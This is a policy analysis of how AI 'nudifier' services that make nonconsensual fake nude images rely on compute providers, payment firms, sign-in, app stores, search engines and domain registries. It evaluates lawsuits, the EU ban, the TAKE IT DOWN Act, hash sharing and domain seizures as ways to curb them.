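No published figure exists for how much processing this takes, so what follows is a rough estimate. If each of those 38 million visits produced one picture, and each picture occupied a card for ten seconds, the sites would need about 105,600 card-hours a month, or 142 cards running day and night. The real number could be much lower, because many visitors leave without making anything, or higher, because the sites need spare cards for busy hours. Mantzarlis found that many of the sites can also turn a photograph into an explicit video. If each visit produced a video that took five minutes to generate, the sites would need more than 4,000 cards.

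An operator that rents this capacity has an account, pays a monthly bill and loses business whenever the processors stop. The provider has months to notice a pattern or receive a complaint. This makes a service a much better target for compute controls than a person who rents one card for 15 minutes.

The price of processing is no obstacle to the operator. At 50 cents an hour, ten seconds of processing costs about 0.14 cents, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found sites charging as little as $1 an image. Even if processing cost a hundred times more, the operator would still make money on each sale, so a provider would have to refuse the customer to stop it. A successful operator might then buy its own hardware. At an assumed $2,500 each, 142 graphics cards would cost about $355,000. Video might need thousands of cards, which would be harder to buy and house, so refusal by providers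 may have more effect on video services than on still-image services.

### How OctoML cut off Civitai

The clearest documented case of a provider withdrawing processing is from December 2023, when OctoML stopped serving Civitai, a site that hosted models and also let visitors generate pictures. OctoML received the visitors' prompts and produced the pictures on Amazon's servers, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Leaked internal messages show that OctoML staff had raised concerns about sexually explicit material, as PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) also reports. According to some of the leaked material, images made for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media published its investigation on 5 December.

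Civitai responded the same day. It began blocking prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, although 404 Media could still produce sexual images of some celebrities. It also began automatically altering any request with a mature theme to keep children out of the result, and had done this for more than 1.4 million images by that evening. OctoML then added its own filter, which blocked even a simple request for a nude woman. A Civitai community manager expected it to block safe pictures as well. Soon afterwards OctoML ended the contract.

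Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and looked for another supplier. By Saturday, four days after the investigation appeared, it announced that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images could return the next day.

OctoML passed two of the tests for a good gatekeeper because it could see the abuse and stop it. Within a week, it failed, or nearly failed, the test of whether the offender can replace the company. Its incentives also mattered. Staff had known about the problem before the article, but OctoML added the filter and left only after the publicity. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could continue the abuse throughout, because Civitai still offered the models for download.

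A supplier has more power over a site when it holds something the site cannot replace. Ding and colleagues record that MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025 after what it called a "critical service provider" permanently ended its service. The site said the resulting data loss made it impossible to continue. Nobody has publicly identified the provider, but the mention of lost data suggests that it supplied storage more than processing. A generator built on an open-weight model is less exposed to such a loss, because its operator can download the model again and run it on another company's machines.

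### Who supplies nudifiers today

There is considerable evidence from 2025 and 2026 about which companies keep nudifier websites online, but very little about whose processors make the pictures. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Lakatos and Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudifiers. A company can deliver a site's pages without handling the photographs that visitors upload, which the site may send elsewhere for processing. Amazon also rents out graphics processors and presumably knows which of these customers rent them, but the published finding does not separate processor rental from hosting or content delivery. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) describes a study of 88 sites that display abusive images. That study names suppliers of web, domain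 and email services, so it has the same limit.

The best recent clue is Mantzarlis's report that at least two of the most visited nudifiers send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the labels are accurate, this begins to fill the gap that Ding and colleagues noted between nudifiers and the models behind them, but only for two sites. It doesn't identify the compute provider, because the weights are public and the model could be running at Alibaba, at any other cloud company or on the operator's own graphics cards.

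Finding the compute providers may be worth the effort. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue describes the sites' infrastructure as highly concentrated, with clusters of connected operators sharing hosting and branding. It is not known whether the sites in a cluster also share a compute provider, but if they do, that provider could interrupt several of them at once by refusing service. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full visibility into how nudifiers process uploaded images or a legally protected way to test the sites with real photographs that people have donated. Only full visibility would reveal the compute provider, because the tests would show what a site does with a photograph but not whose machines it uses.

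### Checking who the customer is

"Know your customer" is a practice that banks use against money laundering. Before opening an account, the bank asks who the customer is, checks the answer against documents or other records, and keeps the result. Such a check at a compute provider, as at a model host, would make it harder for a banned customer to return, but it would not show what the customer is making.

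In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. It drew on a 2021 presidential order about foreign cyberattacks and a 2023 order about AI. Its other provisions included audits and a duty to report foreign transactions that could help train large AI models for malicious cyber activity, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

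The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal lacked a coherent scope and ignored "market realities" about providers' access to customer information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes to deter abuse, which it expected to work better than identity checks. The Chamber has a point about impersonation, since a provider can know a customer's name without knowing that the customer runs a nudifier. But a programme to deter abuse also needs a way to keep banned customers from returning, which an identity check provides.

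The rule appears never to have taken effect. In spring 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* showed no step after consultation closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an older database entry, also lists it as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order, one of the proposal's two foundations, in January 2025.

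Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have caught only part of this misuse. It covered foreign customers, so it would have required nothing of an offender in Ohio, or of OctoML and Civitai, which were both American. Its definition fits a company that rents out processors better than one that runs a fixed model and returns pictures, although the latter can see the abuse. The rule might have helped with an offshore nudifier that rented directly from an American cloud company, but the operator could still have rented through a middleman, and the cloud company would then have checked the middleman instead.

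The United States has since adopted customer checks for a different purpose. A chip-export rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) makes "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures a condition of certain sales to China, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

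Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A card that performs 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second scores 1,600, so the threshold equals 7,500 such cards. The 142 cards in the estimate above would reach about 2% of it. A nudifier could thus serve millions of people while staying far below the threshold, even if its owner were in one of the listed countries.

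The EU's ban on nudification systems, described in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), covers AI systems and what they produce. It may therefore apply to a company that runs an undressing model for other businesses. It is harder to apply to a company that only rents out processors, and it does not require general identity checks on cloud customers.

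A check designed for this misuse could depend on steady use instead of the size of a training run. A provider might verify any customer who keeps ten or more cards busy for a month, which costs about $3,700 at 50 cents an hour per card. Students and artists who rent a card for an afternoon could stay anonymous. Operators would try to divide their work among several accounts and providers, so the check would work better if providers shared information about customers they had banned for abuse. The check would also need an appeal process, because if providers share bans, a mistaken one could shut a lawful business out of several providers at once.

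### Users who generate at home

Action by compute providers doesn't affect people who work on home computers, and more people may be trying to do that. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, published in September 2026 with research by the American Sunlight Project, describes what happened after the anonymous forum 4chan closed a board where users requested sexual fakes. 4chan closed the board in May, the month that platforms' removal duties under the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect. Discussion of AI image-making on another 4chan board increased in late June and jumped in early August. Some of the increase came from users who said they wanted to make sexual images, and some of the advice they exchanged was about working offline on their own machines.

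The search found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September, but it counted all talk about image generation, much of it harmless. Open Measures then narrowed the search with sexual terms and found that the peaks in the two searches often coincided. The number of posts is still a poor measure of how many images were made, and one person can write dozens of posts. The timing fits a reaction to the closure and the new law, but the increase came weeks later, and interest in newly released models could explain some of it.

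If the shift is real, some offenders are moving from places where a company could stop them to their own computers, where no company can. The move also makes things harder for them, because a person who used to send a photograph to a stranger now needs a suitable graphics card and has to get the software to work. Nobody has measured how many give up at that point.

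## Cutting off services that sell ready-made fakes

Someone who cannot run a model at home can pay a nudifier to make the picture instead. The nudifier's operator relies on other companies for most of the work of attracting visitors, processing their photographs and collecting their money. It can replace some of these companies within a day, but it loses customers when others cut it off, even if the site stays online.

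### From photograph to payment

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024, page by page from the home page to the point of payment. For ethical reasons the researchers uploaded no photographs, so the findings describe what the sites advertised, and some sites may have delivered less.

A visitor uploads a photograph, chooses how the person in it should appear and waits for the result. Four of the 20 sites did not require an account. Nineteen specialised in undressing women. Ten stated somewhere that the user needed the consent of the person pictured, but none verified it.

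Eight sites made a nude image for free, then blurred or watermarked it until the visitor paid. On the cheapest plans, an image cost 31 cents on average. More expensive plans typically added speed, better image quality or watermark removal.

An operator does not need to develop a model, and many of the sites stated that they had built on open-source ones. Five of the 20 also sold access to their own system through an API, which lets another website send in photographs and receive the finished pictures. This cost between $20 and $299 a month, and one site's top plan included a manager and a marketing plan. A newcomer can therefore open a nudifier without having a model or processors. Because sites can share a supplier, a count of websites overstates the number of independent producers. Closing a supplier could disable several sites at once, but the supplier may keep operating if only one of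 those sites is closed.

Finding customers seems to cost operators far more than making images. Eight sites had affiliate programmes, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue defines as arrangements that pay third parties a commission for sending visitors or paying customers to a site. The six that disclosed their rates paid between 25% and 50% of the revenue, which they probably wouldn't do if customers came without affiliates. At 40%, an affiliate earns about 12 cents on a 31-cent image, roughly 90 times the 0.14 cents that ten seconds of processing would cost at the rental price assumed earlier.

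Estimates of the trade's total income are rough. Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, estimated that nudifier websites take in up to about $36 million a year, a figure Ding and colleagues also cite. That is small by the standards of the companies that supply these sites, so they would lose little by refusing the business.

### What an operator can replace

Nobody has systematically measured how long a nudifier takes to recover after losing a supplier. The times in this table are judgements based on how the sites work.

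| What the site needs | Who supplies it | Time to replace | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Open-weight developers, or another nudifier's API | About a day | Perhaps some picture quality |
| Sign-in | Google, Discord, Apple | About a day | A little convenience for users |
| Web delivery and security | Cloudflare, Amazon | Days | Speed, and protection from attacks |
| A web address | Domain registrars and registries | About a day | Bookmarks, search ranking and affiliates' links |
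| Card payments | PayPal, card companies, intermediaries | Days to weeks | Customers who will not use cryptocurrency |
| Advertising and search results | Meta, Google, Microsoft | New accounts take a day, but few rivals have the same audience | New customers |
| A place in an app store | Apple, Google | Days to weeks, and again after each removal | Store search and in-app payment |

Many sites that generate nonconsensual nudes depend on Google's sign-in button, and no one has ended that dependence. The button appeared on 12 of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined in 2024, and on 53 of the 85 that Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined a year later. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found it on six of ten leading sites that December. The samples differ, but the share was about 60% each time.

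Google could withdraw its sign-in button from sites that sell fakes without affecting anyone else, but the operators could ask for an email address instead. The button may be more useful as a source of evidence, because a pupil who signs in with it leaves a record linking their Google account to the service. That record could help investigators when a victim already suspects a classmate, though it would not show which photograph the pupil uploaded.

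A new web address is cheap, but a site that relies on regular users and search engines loses that traffic for a while when it moves. A site that buys advertisements can point the next ones at the new address.

Gibson and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 sites accepted cryptocurrency (elsewhere in the paper they say 16), and five accepted nothing else. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. Four gave customers 10–20% off for paying in cryptocurrency. The discount may partly reflect lower fees, but it also suggests that these customers would otherwise prefer to pay another way and that the operators expect trouble from payment companies.

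Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that some of the 85 sites also used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to take card payments, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. Coinbase and Mercuryo sell cryptocurrency, so a customer's card company may see only an ordinary purchase from one of them. To stop these payments, a card company would have to put pressure on the intermediary.

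Gibson and colleagues cite a precedent from junk email. Researchers found that three banks processed all the profits of one spam network, and the network came to a halt once this was known. Nudifiers are harder to stop this way because many already have an alternative to banks, but restricting payments can reduce abuse even if no site closes. In an invented example, 1,000 customers of one site each spend $10 a month at 31 cents an image, making about 32,000 images. If the site loses card payments and 600 customers will not bother with cryptocurrency, the other 400 make about 13,000. The site remains profitable, since the operator still takes $4,000 against processing costs of about $18, but it produces 60% fewer images. The total number of images falls by the same amount only if the 600 do not find another nudifier that accepts their cards, so a payment company achieves much more by refusing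 to serve any nudifier than by dropping one site after a complaint.

Payment companies can also refuse too much. Their pressure on Civitai led to a ban that removed satire along with abuse, and a payment company that avoids everything sexual would cut off lawful sellers of adult material. Under a narrower rule, payment companies could refuse any service that undresses people in uploaded photographs without verifying their consent. Gibson and colleagues note that adult sites such as OnlyFans already check performers' identities and compare them with the people in uploaded content, so consent checks are possible. However, these checks require a company to store sensitive identity documents.

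### The first day of the EU ban

On the morning of 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on nudification systems took effect, Mantzarlis checked the ten most visited nudifier websites and could still open nine of them in Germany and Italy. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

He then tested ten sites with a photorealistic, AI-generated picture of a person, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Their safeguards appeared to be mainly checkboxes and pop-up warnings in which users confirm that they have consent. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen. The sites still depended on Cloudflare and Google, and the platform behind one of them was advertising on Meta.

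The audit is good evidence that the start of the ban did not by itself make the largest operators leave. It cannot show whether the ban will work, because no authority had yet had time to investigate a site or fine its owner. The traffic figures are from before the ban, and they count visits rather than images. Results from two countries cannot be generalized to all 27, and the one site that did not open may have closed, blocked those countries or been temporarily down.

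The ban protects identifiable people, but the test picture showed nobody who exists, so a site that undressed the figure in it did not necessarily break the law. These sites very likely would have accepted a real photograph too, but an outsider cannot prove that without uploading one. Mantzarlis's proposal for legally protected tests with donated photographs would solve this problem.

The EU accounted for about a sixth of the visits, so an operator that blocked every EU country would keep about five-sixths of its audience. Some European users would also get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a visitor appear to be in another country. European customers may spend more than average, though, so the operator could lose more than a sixth of its income.

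According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The maximum matters little if nobody in Europe can find a business's owners or assets. National authorities will do much of the enforcement. Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Network Agency has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act, and nudifiers are only part of that work.

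### Taking operators to court

In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most visited nudifier sites, in the most extensive public case against such operators. He did not know who many of them were, but by March 2025 his office had identified several and amended the complaint. The first settlement followed in May. His office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) reports that Briver LLC, which had allegedly run two sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to operate such a site again. The payment equals the price of about 320,000 images at 31 cents each.

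The case shows that a determined public authority can get results against some hidden owners, but may struggle to serve others or collect money from them. Chiu said in an interview for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) that his office had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant does not respond, against at least three others, and was still trying to serve one more. A default judgment establishes that the defendant has lost, but somebody still has to find assets to collect.

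The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) lists two of the companies that Chiu expected to default as Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ. "OÜ" is the Estonian form of a limited company, which suggests that they are registered in the EU. European authorities may therefore be better placed than a Californian court to reach them, unless the companies are empty shells. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, fined the third company, Itai Tech, £50,000 in November 2025 for running a nudifier without proper age checks, which keep children from using a site but do not protect the women in the photographs.

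It is surprisingly hard to say how many sites San Francisco closed. In June 2025 the City Attorney counted ten that were "offline or no longer accessible in California". Chiu told Mantzarlis in February 2026 that 11 had shut down, "at least in California". But a report in the AI Incident Database quotes his chief deputy as saying that the 11 sites are "no longer in existence". These descriptions cover different outcomes:

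- A site that has closed everywhere can no longer make images for anyone, though its owner may still have the model and the customer list.
- A site that blocks California still works for an offender in Ohio, and for a Californian with a virtual private network. A woman in California gains no protection from someone who lives elsewhere.
- A site that returns under a new name has lost some visitors, but its production may recover within weeks.

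An investigator who can't reach a site from one place on one day can't tell whether the service has shut down, blocked visitors from that country or moved to a new address. To find out, they would have to try the old address from several countries, then look for new sites with the same menus, payment accounts or API.

Some closures would also have happened without a lawsuit. Gibson and colleagues initially found 24 sites, and four of those had disappeared by the final data collection in July 2024, a month before San Francisco sued. Still, the lawsuit probably led to a good part of the 11 closures. Chiu's office reports that some domain registrars and registries were willing to help take sites down, and few of them would have acted on a stranger's complaint. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warn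 such lawsuits may provoke free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Settlements and default judgments leave open whether those challenges would succeed, because nobody argues the question in court.

BABL AI reported that Australia's eSafety Commissioner pushed a major provider of nudify services out of the country. This makes the services less convenient for Australian schoolchildren, who are unlikely to go to great lengths to reach one particular site. It does not stop anyone abroad from making a fake nude image of an Australian.

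Meanwhile, the trade as a whole showed no sign of shrinking. Indicator found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. One of the best-known had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average for the previous winter and spring. The ten most visited sites of October 2026 had almost four times as many visits as the 2025 group. The growth is uncertain because the two lists may contain different sites and the visit counts are an analytics company's estimates.

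### Keeping customers from finding the services

In June 2025 Meta sued one of its advertisers, Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudifiers. 404 Media's *Meta sues nudify app that keeps advertising on Instagram* reports that Meta filed the case in Hong Kong, where the company is based. Filing there avoids the trouble the New Jersey teenager's lawyers had serving papers abroad, but few victims could afford to sue abroad themselves.

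Meta sued Joy Timeline HK over advertisements for "nudify" apps, evidently because there were too many to stop by closing accounts one at a time. According to Particle.news' *Meta Sues Joy Timeline HK for Running 87,000 'Nudify' App Ads*, Meta alleged that the company had used at least 170 business accounts and 135 Facebook pages, changed its web addresses frequently and put harmless pictures in its advertisements to get past review.

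According to Indicator, Meta's lawsuit sought only to stop the company from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, so even a complete victory would leave the nudifiers running. No judgment appears to be public. Other operators kept advertising. Between 10 September and December 2025, Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for 11 nudifying tools, which brought its total for the year to more than 25,000.

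Advertisements deserve particular attention because they reach people who were not looking for a nudifier. A teenager who sees an advertisement on Instagram may try the service out of curiosity. Someone who searches for a nudifier already intends to find one, but search engines make that easy. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which obvious queries on Google, Yahoo and Bing each led to at least one nudifier within the first 20 results. Gibson and colleagues stopped finding new sites after only three articles ranking the "top" nudifiers. A search engine that removed the sites but not these articles would therefore still help users find nudifiers.

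In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo about search results, and to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay about payments. They asked the search companies to steer users away from harmful content and show warnings. They asked the payment companies to refuse sellers reported to them and to look for others themselves. Looking for unreported sellers matters more, since an operator with a new name and account has no complaints against it yet. No published measurement shows what changed afterwards. The letters have no legal force of their own, but they make it difficult for a company to claim ignorance later.

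App stores combine discovery, payment and distribution, so removal does more damage to an app than losing any other single supplier. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women or put them in minimal clothing. Ding and colleagues cite its finding that these apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. The $117 million can't be treated as spending on nudification alone, because some of the apps can also do other things. Revenue of about 17 cents per download suggests that most people paid nothing.

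Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the publicity. But Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes another report by the project, from April 2026, which found that simple searches in both stores still led to nudify apps. In May, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition of 55 groups that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the two companies.

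Chiu did so in a preliminary way in July. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps from its store and Google remove five. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) adds that he gave the companies 28 days, told them to cut ties with the developers and based his argument on their payment systems. That basis makes sense, because a store that collects customers' money and keeps a share cannot easily claim that it only lists apps.

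The problem continued after his deadline, and in November 2026 three senators wrote to Apple, Google and Meta about it. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) describes a common trick in which a developer submits a harmless app and adds the undressing tool in an update after the store approves it. A store will miss this if it reviews each app thoroughly only once. It could run an automatic test after every update, much as Bouchaud and Faddoul propose for demonstration apps on Hugging Face. A developer might still evade the test, for example by switching the tool on later from a server, so the store would also need to repeat the test at random times.

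App stores have power over large companies too. Ding and colleagues note that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes. The owner of a website with no app could ignore such a threat.

On the first day of the EU ban, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing about nudification apps and whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence. Unlike most nudifier operators, these companies have offices and substantial revenue in Europe, so they have to answer. The requests cover the routes by which new customers find nudifiers, but not payment companies, Cloudflare or Google's sign-in button, so they would have little effect on a nudifier with established customers.

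## Removing fakes where they circulate, and measuring what moves elsewhere

A person who finds a fake of herself online can ask the site to delete it. Platforms can look for copies, a court can take away the site's web address, and search engines can stop listing the page. These measures can only limit how far a published fake spreads.

### The 48-hour duty

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images on request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty. Platforms must give people a way to ask for removal, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The duty covers real and AI-made images of adults and children, as the British charity SWGfL notes in *The Take It Down Act Comes into Force*.

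According to the National Law Review, a valid removal request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was not consensual. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* notes that broadband and email providers are exempt. The removal duty also does little about fakes in private groups. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* notes that many circulate there in disappearing messages, which the victim cannot see and so cannot report.

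Two days is quick for a moderation department, but most of a picture's views may already have happened by then. Suppose, as an invented example, that a post's daily views halve each day. Three-quarters of its total views then come in the first two days, so removing it 48 hours after it appears prevents only a quarter. If the victim learns of it after a week and the platform takes another two days to remove it, removal prevents about 0.2%. Removal achieves much more when a picture comes up whenever someone searches for the victim's name, because it can then go on gathering views for years.

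There is some evidence that platforms respond to a legal duty even when they ignore their own rules. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment on X by Qiwei Li of the University of Michigan and others. They uploaded 50 AI-generated nude pictures of people who do not exist, then reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

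The experiment covered one platform before the new duty began, so it supports the idea behind the Act but does not test the Act itself. Few victims could honestly have filed a copyright claim, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it. The Act gives victims a legal claim of their own, but as Li points out, they still have to search for the images, document and report them, and check whether they come back.

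The Act also gives platforms a strong reason to remove too much. A platform that ignores a valid request risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088, while one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is safe from liability. If a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid, and expects the FTC to impose the full penalty for every valid request it ignores, leaving the picture up has an expected cost of about $1,060 and removing it costs nothing. The FTC won't catch every mistake, but platforms still have an incentive to remove the picture. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* adds that the law does not require an appeal process for the person whose picture disappears and sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith. According to Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law*, abusive requests could suppress lawful sexual expression and damage the Act's credibility with the people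 it is meant to help.

The FTC's public enforcement of the duty has so far consisted mainly of letters. In the week before the compliance deadline, its chairman reminded 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, of their obligations. The agency opened a website for complaints and said in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) that it was investigating violations. In September it issued guidance for victims, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it later scheduled a December event for librarians, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026). It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence that it is unwilling to sue, because investigations often take longer than six months. Without published figures on requests and removals, nobody outside the companies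 can say how often they meet the deadline for removing images.

On 20 May the FTC (2026) also sent warning letters to 12 nudifiers because they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. In its template letter, the FTC treats a nudifier as a "covered platform" under the Act. A removal-request requirement is a weak tool against nudifiers, because an operator could comply by adding a request form and go on undressing people in photographs, and a victim cannot report a picture that only the site's customer has seen.

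The Act's ban on publishing such images has had more visible results. Federal prosecutors have used it to charge people, including two men in Brooklyn in May 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), and to take down a website.

### Recognising copies of a picture

A platform that has removed a picture can calculate its hash and refuse later uploads that match. The hashes used for model files work badly for pictures, because saving a photograph at a slightly lower quality changes the whole hash. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture still looks similar. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the picture gives 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy typically differs from the original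 in only a few of these, and an unrelated picture in about half, so a platform might treat any two pictures that differ in fewer than ten places as the same.

Platforms can share hashes without sharing the pictures. SWGfL's StopNCII service calculates the hash on the victim's device, so the intimate picture never leaves it. Participating companies receive the hash and compare it with what users upload. Meta was reportedly the first company to use hashes to find copies of adult NCII and block new ones. Under the Act, a platform need only remove known identical copies on its own service, so it can comply without joining such a scheme. According to The Record, however, the FTC pointed out in its letters that sharing hashes between platforms can limit how far the images circulate.

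Hash sharing was designed for cases where few abusive pictures of a victim exist. A former partner with one real photograph can only repost it, and a hash will block it on every participating site. But someone with a nudifier or an adapter can make a new picture of the same woman in seconds, and its hash will match nothing on the list. Hash sharing therefore works best against images that many people repost, such as a fake of an actress or a video sent round a school. The victim must also have a copy of the picture to submit.

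A shared list also spreads errors. If someone submits the hash of a lawful picture in bad faith, every company using the list may block the picture. Companies can limit the damage by having a person check the first match before they act on the rest, though that means another stranger sees the image.

### Seizing a site's address

Some sites exist to publish fakes, and their operators will not answer removal requests. A court can order the seizure of such a site's domain, the name that people type and browsers look up to find the site's server. Each ending, such as ".com", has an organisation that runs its official list of names. That organisation can point the seized name at a government notice instead, though the server and its files stay where they were. An American company runs ".com", so a US court can take a ".com" address from an operator anywhere in the world.

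In June 2026 the Justice Department and Homeland Security Investigations seized two domains of a site that had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images and videos of well-known women, including politicians and journalists. In *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey calls this the first domain seizure for violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After Italian police told them about the site, American investigators gathered evidence and passed it to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. French police then arrested someone in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency.

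Three months later, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced a second operation (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). It had seized the domains of 12 sites that sold fake sexual videos of about 1,200 real people, mostly women in public life. The case began with a complaint from one woman who had found images of herself, according to Lane's *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* (2026). A removal request from her would have covered only her own images, but the investigation took all 12 sites offline.

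The June operation is more likely to have a lasting effect, because an operator who faces charges and has lost the money will find it hard to start again. Manhattan prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced their seizures. Unless they have also seized the servers, whoever ran the sites can put the same files behind a new domain name, and can choose one with an ending that American courts do not control. The district attorney's office evidently expects this, since it says it will keep monitoring the sites to stop them from returning under other domains. District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running.

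### What search engines still list

Search engines can keep listing a site's pages after the site has disappeared. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) found this in *Targeted and Ignored* when checking how many members of the European Parliament (MEPs) appear on sites with sexual fakes. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, they searched for the names of all 720 members on 200 domains known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or intrusive photographs of women in public life. They used ten custom versions of Google's search engine, each limited to 20 of the domains, and downloaded no images.

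They count 50 members as affected, 46 of them women. That is roughly one in six of the women in the Parliament and about one in a hundred of the men. The affected members come from parties across the political spectrum. The cases differ greatly in seriousness, though, and one member can appear in several rows of this table.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Fake sexual images that were still online | 8 |
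| A page that pairs the member's portrait or biography with a link to a nudifier | 22 |
| Another live page or a request that names the member | 11 |
| A search record whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search record from a domain that authorities or others had removed | 26 |

Confirmed fakes were online for only eight members, all women. Some of the other results may involve no fake, because such sites also put politicians' names on empty pages to attract search traffic, so it would be wrong to say that 50 members have been the subject of deepfake pornography. The audit could also have missed cases, since it covered only 200 sites that Google lists and no private channels.

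The most useful finding for a search engine is that 46 of the 50 members had at least one leftover record, meaning one that led to missing content or a removed domain. Ten had results from the site the Justice Department had seized almost four months earlier, and ten had results from domains New York prosecutors had seized that month. A person who clicks such a result finds no fake, but the listing still ties a politician's name to a pornographic site, and anyone who wants the material can learn from it which name to look for elsewhere.

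Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop every result for a domain as soon as authorities have seized it. This would have almost no effect on lawful users, because a court has already examined the site and only a notice remains on it. It would also save the women a good deal of work, because Shultz and colleagues note that the right to erasure in EU data protection law operates one web address and one person at a time. A search engine would need only a reliable list of seizures from the authorities and a way to restore a domain's results if a court reverses its decision.

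The authorities may be partly at fault. A seized domain often shows the same notice at every old address. If the server returns a success code for each of these pages, a search engine may take a long time to detect that the original pages are gone. Whoever controls the domain could set the server to return a code showing that the pages no longer exist.

Dropping seized domains would not help the eight members whose fakes were still online or the 22 whose portraits appeared beside links to nudifiers. But the audit took only about 7,200 searches, if each name went once through each of the ten engines, and Google could run the same check on its own index every day. Politicians' names are easy to check because they are public and mostly unusual, but a search engine would still need a private person with a common name to report the fakes herself.

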